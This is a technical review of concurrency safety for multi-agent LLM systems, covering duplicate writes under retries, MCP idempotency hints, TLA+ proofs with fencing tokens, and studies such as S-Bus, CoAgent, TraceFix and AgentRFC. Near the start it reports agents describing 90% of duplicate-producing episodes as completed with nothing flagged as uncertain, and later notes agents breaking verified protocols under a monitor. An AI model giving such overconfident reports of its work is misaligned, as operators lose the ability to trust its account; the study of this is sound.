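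Frontier models also duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check them (13%) than when they could read the result (about 30%), because without a check they usually asked the simulated operator. Offering a read that can't show requests in flight may therefore lead to more duplicate writes than offering no read at all.

In the main experiment, agents reported 90% of the 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate as completed. In 80%, they also listed nothing as uncertain. Some of these reports are excusable, since an agent has no evidence of a duplicate after redelivery. Even so, an operator can't use the agent's report in place of a record of effects kept by the service.

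LIMBO uses simulated services and fairly short tasks, and Li added the experiments on keys and waiting after registering the original plan. Unlike the first proposition, the 4% figure depends on these choices, although the mechanism behind it is simple and the drop was large.

### Checking before resending

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) presents a more favourable picture of checking. It describes a wrapper placed between an agent and its tools. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the intended effect has happened. If it has, the wrapper reports success. If not, it resends the call with the same idempotency key. If the check is inconclusive, it uses up an attempt without resending.

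The team ran 300 episodes with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of episodes with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. With 25 episodes in each group, the reduction was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of task and fault level.

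The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favour, because the agent without it was told to resend without checking and to leave out keys. A separate test suggests that resending did little good. An agent that checked but never resent had duplicates in 20% of runs and completed 80% of its tasks, compared with 28% and 72% for the full wrapper.

Li rebuilt the wrapper's checking step, without the keys, and tested it on four models. Exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model and stayed within a percentage point for the other three, which already checked on their own. Under late commits, a version that also allowed for the documented lag had duplicates in 62% of episodes, compared with 61% without it.

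Checking first thus works when the effect is already visible, as when the reply was lost but the read is up to date. The first proposition shows that it fails when the original request is still in flight, unless the service also honours a stable key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that a small window for duplicates remains without keys, but with delays like those in LIMBO, the window is not small. Their keys are hashes of the agent's identity, the action, its content and a time period. If the model repeats a call in the next period, the key changes and the service doesn't recognise the duplicate. The service also treats two identical messages as one if the model deliberately sends both within the same period.

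Checking can also make a model less likely to ask the operator, which is safer. Li tested a more elaborate wrapper with a notice to the model that the wrapper would check before any identical resend. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

### What the Model Context Protocol says

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server can set a tool's `idempotentHint` to true, meaning that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is false. A March 2026 post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client may read this setting. The post also stresses that the setting is a hint that enforces nothing, and that clients must not trust it from an untrusted server.

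The hint can mislead even when the server's developer sets it in good faith. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide to building MCP tools, marks a tool that deletes users as idempotent because deleting the same user twice changes nothing further. This is right if the service never reuses a user's identifier. A tool that deletes a database by name would pass the same test, since a second Delete immediately after the first has nothing to erase. But in the six-step counterexample, another agent creates a database with that name between the two Deletes. When many agents run in parallel, an operation must be safe to repeat whatever has happened since the first call, not just immediately afterward.

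The July 28, 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made ambiguous results more prominent. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers using the protocol's HTTP transport no longer redeliver messages after a broken connection, and the client must send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The request ID therefore cannot serve as an idempotency key, and the changelog does not introduce a separate one.

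A broken connection also counts as a cancellation, but the work may continue. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) allows a server to ignore a cancellation if the work has finished or cannot be cancelled, and warns that the notice may arrive too late. A client that follows the rules can therefore send a second Delete while the first is still running. The protocol proposal behind this change requires work that must survive a broken connection to use tasks, an extension that lets the client fetch a result later. The client can use the task's identifier to find out what happened, but it won't have the identifier if the first reply never arrived.

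Li argues that MCP should add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a declared way to check the outcome of each write, and published limits on delays. Until then, each service has to define its own. Services can build on the July revision, which lets servers connect one call to another by issuing identifiers, called handles, that agents pass back as ordinary arguments. The deletion service could return a handle with each snapshot, tied to the generation and version of the database, and require it for Delete. If an agent altered the handle, the service would refuse the call, whereas an altered idempotency key would make an old request look new.

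## Does the result hold for any number of agents?

A model checker needs a fixed number of agents, but operators may not know how many will call their service. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial product that puts up to a hundred agents on one job. The result for the deletion service with an atomic Delete holds for any number of agents.

### A proof that never counts the agents

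Suppose we name the callers in the specification and let any of them take any step:

```
Next == \E a \in Agents : Write(a) \/ Snapshot(a) \/ Delete(a)
```

The service treats all callers alike, so the definitions of the three actions never use `a`. "Some agent takes a Write step" therefore means the same as "a Write step happens". With one or more agents, the formula is equivalent to the earlier `Next`, which had no agents.

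`Safe` is also an inductive invariant, as the short proof at the start showed. The database exists at first, Write and Snapshot run only while it exists and do not remove it, and Delete runs only when the two version numbers are equal and changes neither. No step of that proof depends on the number of agents or the highest version, so it covers every size of the model.

A proof can fail because an invariant is true but not inductive, as with SafeCap's false alarms. Suppose we repair the two-step design by refusing every Write while a deletion is cleared, as the database's row in the interlocking table requires. `Safe` now holds in every reachable state, but the induction still fails. `Safe` also holds in an unreachable state where a deletion is cleared and the snapshot is stale, and Remove would violate `Safe` from there. To exclude that state, we add the condition `cleared => snap = ver`.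 Check establishes it by comparing the two numbers, Snapshot preserves it by making them equal, and the service refuses any Write that would break it. The two conditions together are inductive, again for any number of agents. In larger systems, finding such extra conditions is often the hard part of the proof.

With this repair, if an agent crashes while Remove is waiting for it to confirm, nobody can write to the database again. The service therefore has to record which agent has reserved the database and when the reservation ends, which makes the service's state depend on its callers.

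### When each agent has its own state

Suppose an agent can be idle, waiting for a reservation, holding one, waiting for approval, or approved. Ten agents with these five states have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters. There are (*n* + *k* − 1)!/(*n*!(*k* − 1)!) ways to distribute *n* agents over *k* states, which for ten agents and five states is 14!/(10!·4!) = 1,001.

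This saving, which TLC can also make with identical databases, is called symmetry reduction. It works only if swapping two agents never changes what can happen next. A service breaks the symmetry if it favours the agent with the lowest ID or lets only a supervisor approve deletions, although in the second case the remaining agents may still be interchangeable.

For a hundred agents, symmetry reduction leaves at most 4,598,126 combinations, which TLC could handle if the rest of the state is small. But the result would not cover 101 agents. Small models can also miss errors that occur only with more agents. For example, if a service should allow five deletions at once but a mistake lets it allow six, checking a model with five agents will not find the error.

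### Cutoffs and undecidability

Checking a small model is sometimes enough. A cutoff is a number of processes large enough that a property that holds at that number also holds for every larger system. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) reports that many distributed algorithms have cutoffs, including algorithms for mutual exclusion, which lets only one process use a resource at a time.

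The best-known early results are for token rings, where processes are arranged in a circle and pass around a token that gives its holder permission to act. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) presents the cutoffs that Emerson and Namjoshi proved for these rings. The cutoff depends on the kind of property being checked. If it is 2, checking a ring of two processes shows whether the property holds for every larger ring. The theorem assumes that the token carries no information. If the token carries even one bit, no algorithm can solve the general problem.

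If extra agents can always stay silent, a cutoff exists, but knowing that is not much help. If a service first becomes unsafe with *m* agents, it is also unsafe with every larger number, so *m* is a cutoff. If it never becomes unsafe, 1 is a cutoff. We can't tell which case applies without answering the original question. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which a process can reach a certain state only if the system has at least 16 processes. For protocols in which one process can signal all the others at once, cutoffs can be far too large to use.

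Apt and Kozen proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986) that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for all such systems whether a property holds for every number of processes. This is true even if each process has finitely many states, according to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024).

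The standard argument for this uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an unlimited tape. Suppose each of *n* processes stores one cell of the tape, and neighbours pass along a marker for the machine's position. The processes can then simulate the machine as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. If the forbidden state is "the machine has halted", the system is safe for every *n* exactly when the machine never halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all machines.

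The theorem rules out a universal method, but a proof about a particular service may still be possible. Algorithms exist for restricted classes of services. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* surveys how hard it is to decide safety when all processes run the same finite-state program and have no identities. For services outside such classes, an engineer can supply an inductive invariant and use a proof tool to check that each kind of step preserves it.

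### An expired lease

A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. Suppose the deletion service grants two-minute leases, and only the leaseholder should change the database. An agent's lease may easily expire between two calls while its language model reasons. A fencing token is a number that rises with each new leaseholder.

| Time | Event | Latest token | Version | Snapshot |
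|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Agent A gets the lease with token 1 | 1 | 7 | None |
| 0:05 | A takes a snapshot and starts reasoning about whether to delete the database | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2:00 | A's lease expires | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2:10 | Agent B gets the lease with token 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2:20 | B writes new data | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 2:30 | B takes a snapshot | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3:00 | A sends Delete with token 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

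Without the token, the service would accept A's Delete. The snapshot is current, the database still has the same generation number, and the idempotency key is new because A has not sent this request before. B's data would survive in the snapshot, but B would lose the database in the middle of its work. Having A check its lease before sending Delete would not protect B, because the lease could expire between the check and the deletion.

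With the token, the service rejects A's request because 1 is not the latest number. A then has to get a new lease, read the database again and reconsider.

In the specification, `token` is the latest number issued and `held[a]` is the last one that agent `a` received. At the start, `token` is 0 and every entry of `held` is `none`.

```
Acquire(a) == /\ token' = token + 1
              /\ held' = [held EXCEPT ![a] = token + 1]
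              /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, gone>>

Delete(a) == /\ ~gone
             /\ snap = ver
             /\ held[a] = token
             /\ gone' = TRUE
             /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, token, held>>
```

The `EXCEPT` expression changes only agent `a`'s entry. Write and Snapshot get the same extra guard as Delete. Acquire has no guard, so in the model an agent can take over at any moment. This covers the case where a faulty clock makes a lease expire early, and the safety proof needs no assumption about time.

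We want to prove that no two agents ever hold the latest token, but this condition is not inductive on its own. Suppose `token` is 5 and B's entry in `held` is 6. The condition is true because nobody holds the latest token, but if A now acquires the lease, both agents hold 6. To exclude that state, we add the condition that no entry in `held` is higher than `token`. Acquire then gives a single agent a number higher than all existing ones, and the other actions change neither `token` nor `held`. The proof works for any number of agents and leases.

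The added condition relates each agent separately to the shared counter. *Model Checking in Bits and Pieces* (2013) examines invariants of this form, called split invariants, and notes that they are closely related to whether a result for a few processes also holds for any number.

Comparing the agent's name instead of a number would be weaker, because if A later got the lease again, a delayed request from its first lease would still carry the right name. So each request must include the token A held when it sent the request. To show such delays, the model would need a set of messages like the one for generation numbers.

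The component that changes the data must check the token in the same step. If a separate service grants the leases, the storage system can remember the highest token it has seen and refuse lower ones. But A could still delete the database after B gets the lease if B hasn't contacted the storage system yet. B should therefore call the storage system with its new token before relying on anything it has read.

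An agent that uses a language model may also mistake the refusal "token 1 is outdated, the latest is 2" for a formatting error and resend the request with 2. The service should therefore check that the authenticated session sending a token is the one that received it.

Fencing doesn't determine how long a lease should last. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) leaves open the similar question of how a system can automatically cancel provisional changes after a while without interrupting legitimate work that takes hours. With a fencing token, a badly chosen lease length wastes work but doesn't let an outdated call through.

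### S-Bus

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) combines model checking, a proof for any number of agents, and tests of running code. S-Bus is a server through which agents read and change shared pieces of text. It records which version of each piece an agent has read. When the agent submits a change, called a commit, S-Bus rejects it if the piece being changed is no longer at the version the agent expected, or if another piece the agent read has since changed.

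In Khan's example, two agents read that a project uses the database PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the project to SQLite. The first two have already written code for PostgreSQL, so S-Bus rejects their commits. They read the new setting and redo the work.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive TLC search, three agents | 20,763,484 states, no violation | The design with three agents, within the model's limits |
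| Reduced TLC search, four agents | 2,811,301 states, no violation | The design with four agents and tighter limits |
| Machine-checked proof | 687 proof obligations, one unproved axiom | The design with any number of agents |
| Test runs | No structural corruption in 884,110 commits | The code, under the timings that occurred |

The four-agent search has fewer states than the three-agent one because Khan lowered the limits on versions and retries. A full search with four agents is still to be done.

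The proof holds for any number of agents, but its main theorem is modest. The theorem is that a commit takes effect only if the other pieces of text are still at the versions the agent read, which is almost exactly what the server's guard checks. The unproved axiom is a basic fact about functions and is unlikely to be wrong. Nobody has proved that the server's code follows the specification.

Khan describes the figure of 884,110 as commits, but it equals the sum of the commit *attempts* in four experiments. In one of them, with 200,880 attempts, every agent had its own piece of text and no conflicts occurred, so the runs never tested whether the server would refuse an outdated commit. The most demanding experiment had 472,750 attempts, of which 427,308 were rejected because they conflicted with another agent's change. If these conflicts were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that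 fewer than about seven in a million outdated commits get through. This bound pools S-Bus with comparison systems built on PostgreSQL and Redis, so it is weaker for S-Bus alone. We also can't infer much from it about rare timings that the tests never produced.

The formal results assume cooperative agents that don't submit false version numbers, so the guarantee is weaker than one for arbitrary callers. S-Bus also can't detect what an agent remembers from its conversation. In one experiment, only 26.1% of the pieces agents used had been fetched in the same step. S-Bus can detect many of the others by keeping its record for the whole session.

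Adding agents can also slow them down, even if none breaks the safety property. When 16 agents competed for one piece of text, 85.6% of attempts failed. If attempts are independent, an agent has only a 54% chance of succeeding within five tries and needs 20 tries for a 95% chance.

A valid order of changes also doesn't guarantee sensible content. In 90 trials where four agents wrote to the same text with S-Bus's checks on, every final text contradicted itself. Without the checks, fewer did (77 of 90), because many contributions were overwritten. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only when each agent has its own piece to write.

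### Locks, restarts and CoAgent

S-Bus checks each commit separately, but an operator may want a whole task to behave as if no other agent were running. The usual goal is serializability, which means the result matches one the agents could have produced by working one after another.

Databases have two classic ways to achieve this. With two-phase locking, a transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and, in the common strict form, keeps the locks until it finishes. With optimistic concurrency control, a transaction works without locks and checks at the end whether anything it read has changed. If so, it discards its work and starts again.

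Lyu and colleagues argue that locking and the optimistic method both suit agents poorly. A database transaction may take milliseconds, but an agent can reason for minutes, so its locks block others for a long time and a restart discards a lot of work. Agents also read widely, for example by searching a whole code repository, which makes conflicts more likely. Many of their actions take effect immediately outside the database, so the optimistic method can't hold them back until its final check, and locking can't simply undo them when it has to cancel one of two agents that are waiting for each other.

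The paper's main example has two agents working on a live cluster of services. Agent A repairs services that run a faulty software image, and Agent B creates a test copy of one of these services. A lists the faulty services before the copy exists, and B reads the original service's image before A repairs that service. Both agents report success, but the copy has the faulty image. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began.

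CoAgent gives each agent a rank at the start. The agents then work in parallel, and the final result should match running them one at a time from lowest rank to highest. If an agent changes something a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the higher-ranked agent, whose language model decides what to repair. In the example, B changes only the image of its copy. If two writes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them with a reverse operation prepared in advance, then reapplies them in the right order. Operations that can't be undone, such as payments, wait until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

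The ranks prevent endless repairs. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each notified the other of every change, they would keep halving the numbers. But notifications go only from lower to higher ranks, so the second agent corrects its value and stops.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each.

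| Method | Time in the cluster example | Final state in the example | Mean speed on all ten pairs, relative to one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Across all the pairs, uncoordinated agents succeeded in only 13% of trials. Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as running the agents one at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many.

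CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that a notified agent correctly judges what to repair. The proof therefore depends on the language model's behaviour, a dependence the arbitrary-caller approach was meant to avoid. In five of the 100 trials, the agent judged incorrectly. Each trial had only two agents, so the results don't show how well CoAgent works with many. An irreversible operation by the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99.

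The case against locking also depends on how the locks work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) tested a version that drops a conflicting operation instead of making it wait. Agents can't deadlock under this version because they never wait, but some of their work doesn't get done. In runs with GPT-4o, it eliminated the measured anomaly in all three workloads. The paper recommends this method when wasted model calls are a bigger problem than missed collaboration.

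None of these objections applies to the atomic Delete. The service locks the database only while it handles one call, not while the agent reasons, and if it refuses a call, the agent loses only that call instead of its whole task.

### Is concurrency the main problem?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency failures, and that developers should prioritize concurrency control. They cite an experiment in which coding agents with separate copies of a repository scored 63.3%, while agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5%, lower than the 57.2% scored by a single agent.

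Other parts of their evidence are weaker. They link "inter-agent misalignment", which made up 36.9% of failures in one dataset, to outdated reads and inconsistent state. But agents can misunderstand each other without a race condition, so this figure doesn't show how many failures concurrency control would prevent.

Yang and colleagues also argue that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, whatever the model. This is their reply to the objection that better models will resolve conflicts themselves. A simple calculation supports their claim for agents that share data. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of a conflict, ten agents have a 36% chance of at least one, and 50 agents have a more than 99.99% chance. Agents working on separate data may have no conflicts, and Yang and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. They consider neither locking nor optimistic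 control best in every case.

Mraz and colleagues agree that better models won't solve the problem, but they doubt that serializability suits long, nested agent tasks. In one of their coding experiments, running subtasks in parallel saved about 40% of the time but produced errors. A revised plan that ran conflicting subtasks in order succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. But the planner could learn from the failed plan, so the result doesn't show that it could have found the conflicts in advance.

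They also propose that outside services accept writes that take effect only if the data an agent relied on hasn't changed. The deletion service could do this by requiring each Delete to include the version the agent last read. In the lease example, A read version 7 and B wrote version 8, so the service would refuse A's Delete even without a lease. If B had only been reading the database, the version would still match, and only the fencing token would stop the deletion.

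## What has been model checked in systems built for AI agents?

An airline may want its customer-service agent to cancel a booking only after the customer has agreed. According to *Concordat* (2026), almost every deployed agent framework states such a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions for the language model. The model can still call any tool at any turn, and the operator trusts it to use them in the right order. Concordat, a system for programming agents, instead lists the states in which each tool is allowed and withholds the tool in all others, so the agent has no cancellation tool to call until the customer has agreed.

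If a rule is in the agent's prompt, a model checking result covers only agents that follow their instructions. If the service enforces the rule, the checked model describes which calls the service accepts, so the result holds for any caller. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes models that treat the language model as an oracle with unpredictable answers. The checker then explores only the answers the modeller has listed, but it explores all of them.

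### A protocol written by a language model

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a language model to write a protocol for a group of agents and TLC to find its errors. The starting point is a description of a task in ordinary English, such as several developers building parts of a program with one shared build server. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share, and the channels through which they send messages. Each channel has named senders and receivers and carries only certain kinds of message.
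2. A program checks the topology for simple mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
3. The language model writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. Where an agent may decide either way, for example to approve a draft or send it back, the code contains both branches and TLC explores both.
4. TLC searches for a violation. If it finds one, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC runs again.
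5. The pipeline copies the verified steps into the agents' prompts. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

TLC checks four main properties, all of them safety properties:

| Property | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two agents hold the same lock |
| Deadlock freedom | Some agents are unfinished, but no step is possible |
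| No orphan locks | An agent finishes while it still holds a lock |
| Channel drainage | All agents have finished, but a message remains unread |

By default, a channel may hold at most three messages. TLC treats a run that would exceed this limit as a violation instead of silently skipping it.

One of the hardest tasks has seven agents (four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor) produce a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock in the protocol after 97 steps. The analyst had answered one request from each researcher and stopped. The reviewer then sent one section back, and its researcher asked the analyst for new figures. This left the researcher waiting for the analyst, the reviewer waiting for the researcher, and the editor waiting for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps working until every researcher has finished. The reviewer had a similar fault, and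 after a second repair TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

The benchmark has 48 tasks: 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. TLC verified 30 protocols (62.5%) at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones, 12 of the medium ones and 4 of the hard ones. The other 18 needed one to four repairs each. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that took too long, three with syntax errors and one with an unread message. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, even with seven agents. Taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known way to avoid deadlock, and the language model reproduced it reliably. The errors arose where agents exchanged messages and could go back to an earlier step.

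Unlike the other repairs, which removed a known fault, the five repairs for slow searches made the model smaller. The language model lowered the message limit or simplified how agents retry. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can remove behaviour that the task was meant to include. TLC could not finish checking one hard manufacturing task within 300 seconds, even at the default limit of three messages, but the main results list that task as verified in under a minute. Its verification therefore seems to depend on a tighter limit or a simpler model.

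### Four ways to run the agents

The team then had agents carry out the 48 tasks in simulated environments. It tested each task with four runtimes, two language models and three levels of injected faults (none, one or two), and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. An injected fault might be a failed compilation or an instrument that wouldn't calibrate.

The four runtimes differ in what constrains the agents. Under the monitor, the prompts contain the verified steps, and the runtime rejects operations outside the topology. The prompts-only runtime has the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but doesn't check operations against the topology. A strict mediator carries out all lock and message operations on the agents' behalf. In the chat-only runtime, agents have a shared chat room and no locks or channels. These are the results with GPT-5 mini, from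 432 runs of each:

| Runtime | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting all objectives | Mean share of objectives met | Tool calls that met a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mediator | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% |
| Monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| Prompts only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress. The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, yet it missed at least one objective in 55.3% of its runs. Deadlocks and livelocks can explain at most 4.5 percentage points of that figure, so more than nine in ten of the unsuccessful runs had another cause. Xia and colleagues blame unexpected tool-call failures, which the mediator had no way to adapt to. Two thirds of the runs contained at least one injected fault, which made this weakness more visible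 than it would be with fewer faults.

This result doesn't imply that a service should leave the order of calls to the agents. The mediator's agents seem to have got stuck when something happened that the script didn't cover. A guard is less restrictive than a script, since an agent whose Delete is refused can still take a new snapshot, try later or ask a person.

With the weaker GPT-5 nano, mean completion fell by about 15 points under both the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two runtimes. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with halving the loss, but enforcement explains the difference better than verification does, because the prompts-only agents had instructions from the same protocol. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations with the stronger model, about three per run, and 2,350 with the weaker one. The monitor and the mediator allowed no lock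 violations, while prompts alone allowed 8 with the stronger model and 42 with the weaker one.

Coordinating several agents also cost more than using one. Designing and verifying a protocol cost about $4.33 per task and took ten minutes. Each run under the monitor then cost $0.19 and took 93 seconds, while a single agent cost $0.10 and took about 304 seconds. An operator who doesn't need the speed could avoid the coordination problem by using one agent.

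### What verification added

A separate paired test isolates the effect of verification. For each of 15 tasks, the team ran a version of the protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both under the monitor, with 270 runs split evenly between them. With the versions that passed, the share of runs ending in deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% (42 runs) to 14.1% (19 runs), and mean completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without injected faults. The test could include only tasks for which some version of the protocol had failed, so the result applies to protocols that needed repair, not to the 30 that passed at once.

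In one of these tasks, the failed protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let another agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this circular wait. None of the nine runs with the failed protocol deadlocked, although some missed objectives, so those runs alone would have been poor evidence that the protocol was free of deadlocks.

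Nineteen runs with verified protocols still got stuck. The monitor checks who sends which message and who takes which lock, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps, so an agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order and recreate a deadlock that TLC had ruled out. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to such departures from the protocol. The count combines deadlocks and livelocks, and TLC didn't check for livelock, so some of the 19 could be livelocks that the verified protocol itself permits.

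The team left liveness out because legitimate protocols may loop forever, as when a reviewer rejects every draft. Requiring every run to finish would wrongly rule out these protocols, but a weaker property could still be useful, namely that the editor eventually receives the paper if the reviewer eventually approves each section. Checking this would reveal an agent starved by the others while still allowing the reviewer to keep rejecting drafts.

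The runtime could close the gap in step order by recording each agent's progress through the protocol and rejecting any operation that isn't next. On the project's web page, Xia and colleagues call this the most immediate open direction. Such a record would be a workflow state machine, and it would prevent agents from breaking the protocol, which they are now only asked to follow. The protocol would then need a branch for every ordinary tool failure, or the runtime might get stuck as the mediator did.

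### Checking the text of protocols

Operators can also ask what a public protocol obliges a service to refuse. *AgentRFC*, from March 2026, examines five protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), which is for delegating work between agents. Its method leads from the published text to tests of real software:

1. Collect the specifications, data formats, examples and reference software. If they conflict, the normative text takes precedence, and the conflict goes on record as an ambiguity.
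2. Extract each clause that affects behaviour or safety, with its source and its strength: must, should, may or not specified. MCP yielded 37 clauses from eight documents.
3. Turn the clauses into structured records that separate what the protocol does, what can happen in its environment and what an adversary can do.
4. Compile the records into TLA+ and check the 11 principles with TLC.
5. Translate counterexamples into calls to real software and see whether it behaves in the same way.

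One principle, for example, requires that a credential stop working when its session closes:

```
session_state[s] = "CLOSED" => credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

This has the same form as `Safe`, the deletion service's invariant. In the MCP model, TLC reaches a state where the session is closed but the credential still works, without any action by an adversary.

*AgentRFC* reports 33 violations in specifications and 42 tests on real software. Some of the principles it checks restate a protocol's requirements, some restate its recommendations, and the researchers added others where the protocol has no rule. Only breaking a requirement counts as non-conformance, and most of the violations don't do that. The credential example doesn't either, since MCP only recommends that tokens expire.

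*AgentRFC* also has two categories for findings that may be false. "Model-fail" means the formal model contains an assumption the documents don't support, so the counterexample is an artefact. "Ambiguity-fail" means the documents can be read as either permitting or forbidding the behaviour. These categories matter because translation is a common source of error, as the roughly 70 specification errors in the EV7 processor project showed. *AgentRFC* gives no totals for either category and withholds many details until the affected developers have had time to respond.

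### Does the June paper replace AgentRFC?

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger study with the same first two authors. It covers the same five protocols and uses nearly the same method, now called AgentThread.

| | *AgentRFC*, March | Zheng and colleagues, June |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in single protocols | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on real software | 42 | 80 |
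| Models that combine two protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Violated properties in combined models | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The June paper in practice replaces AgentRFC, though it doesn't say so. AgentRFC calls its results preliminary and promises a complete version. The two papers also describe one protocol, ANP, differently. AgentRFC presents it as a negotiation protocol with a vague specification, whereas the June paper presents it as a networking protocol with identity checks and encryption, the strongest built-in mechanisms of the five protocols. This difference shows how much the results depend on how a specification's text is translated into a model.

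The newer figures also need care. Of 55 combinations of protocol and check, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 didn't apply or weren't part of the study. Zheng and colleagues say implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 failures, but their summary of those tests lists 20 checks that failed in both specification and software. The table of TLC runs on single protocols has 24 violated invariants, so the 35 failures don't correspond one to one with counterexamples. Some of the 80 tests inspect source code for a missing mechanism instead of running the software. The general finding that the protocols leave out many controls is more reliable than any of these totals.

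The AgentRFC models have only two or three agents, and those in the later study have at most 12 operations. These limits matter little for the violations, but the ten passes hold only within them.

### When two protocols meet

The main addition in both papers is the study of protocols in combination. Software called a bridge may use the result of a call under one protocol in a request under another. Zheng and colleagues build a model from the two protocols' existing actions, the bridge's actions, and a list of what the bridge may read, write or do. TLC then checks whether properties that matter in each protocol still hold when the bridge connects the two.

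Properties that hold for two protocols separately often fail when a bridge connects them. One protocol may require a person's consent for an operation while the other has no provision for consent, so an operation that crosses the bridge may never receive it. Each protocol may log its own messages while the bridge's actions appear in neither log. Checking each protocol separately can't reveal these failures. The same kind of failure occurred when a separate storage system's expiry schedule deleted the last snapshot.

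The June study counted different properties, so the fall from 20 failures in 21 to 30 in 43 isn't a sign of improvement. The new properties include 12 checks that the bridge preserves something it should, such as records of who delegated what. The study also modelled only pairs of protocols, since adding a third would enlarge the search and make it harder to see which crossing caused a failure.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each control. In 18 of 32 gaps, a specification names a responsible party, but the software provides no mechanism for carrying out the control. No protocol covers responsibility for the bridge. An operator who wants a snapshot before every deletion therefore can't guarantee one by adopting a protocol. The guard has to be in the service that holds the data, because every call arrives there regardless of which protocols it passed through.

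### Holding back a keystroke

Some interfaces for agents have no named operations. Many coding agents, for example, type commands into a terminal, and some commands ask a question before they act. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts a database migration and queues a command to change directory once it finishes. The migration script unexpectedly asks for confirmation, but the agent never sees the question. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent's commands, types the queued text, and the script takes it as the answer and rebuilds the database.

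Closing the program's input does not solve the problem. Of 156 commands the team tested this way, 18 reported success without doing what was asked, and 12 acted without the confirmation they normally request. The team added Receipt to the harness. It leaves the input open, detects from the operating system that a program is waiting, and tells the agent.

Its protocol has two active parts. A sender types the agent's keystrokes, and an observer watches for waiting programs and may interrupt them. Let *E* be the list of reports published so far, |*E*| its length, and *c* the number that the agent has read. The sender may deliver a keystroke only if

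*c* = |*E*| and (a program is waiting ⇒ the agent has seen its question).

This is a guard like that of Delete, applied to every keystroke. The full protocol forbids seven orders of events:

| Forbidden order | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|
| The harness interrupts a program, and an older keystroke then reaches the shell | Sender and observer share a lock, and the sender waits while a report is unread |
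| The harness interrupts a program before delivering input already scheduled for it | The observer waits until no input is scheduled |
| A report describes a program as waiting after it has exited | The observer checks again before it interrupts |
| A scheduled keystroke answers a question the agent hasn't seen | The sender holds the keystroke and reports the question |
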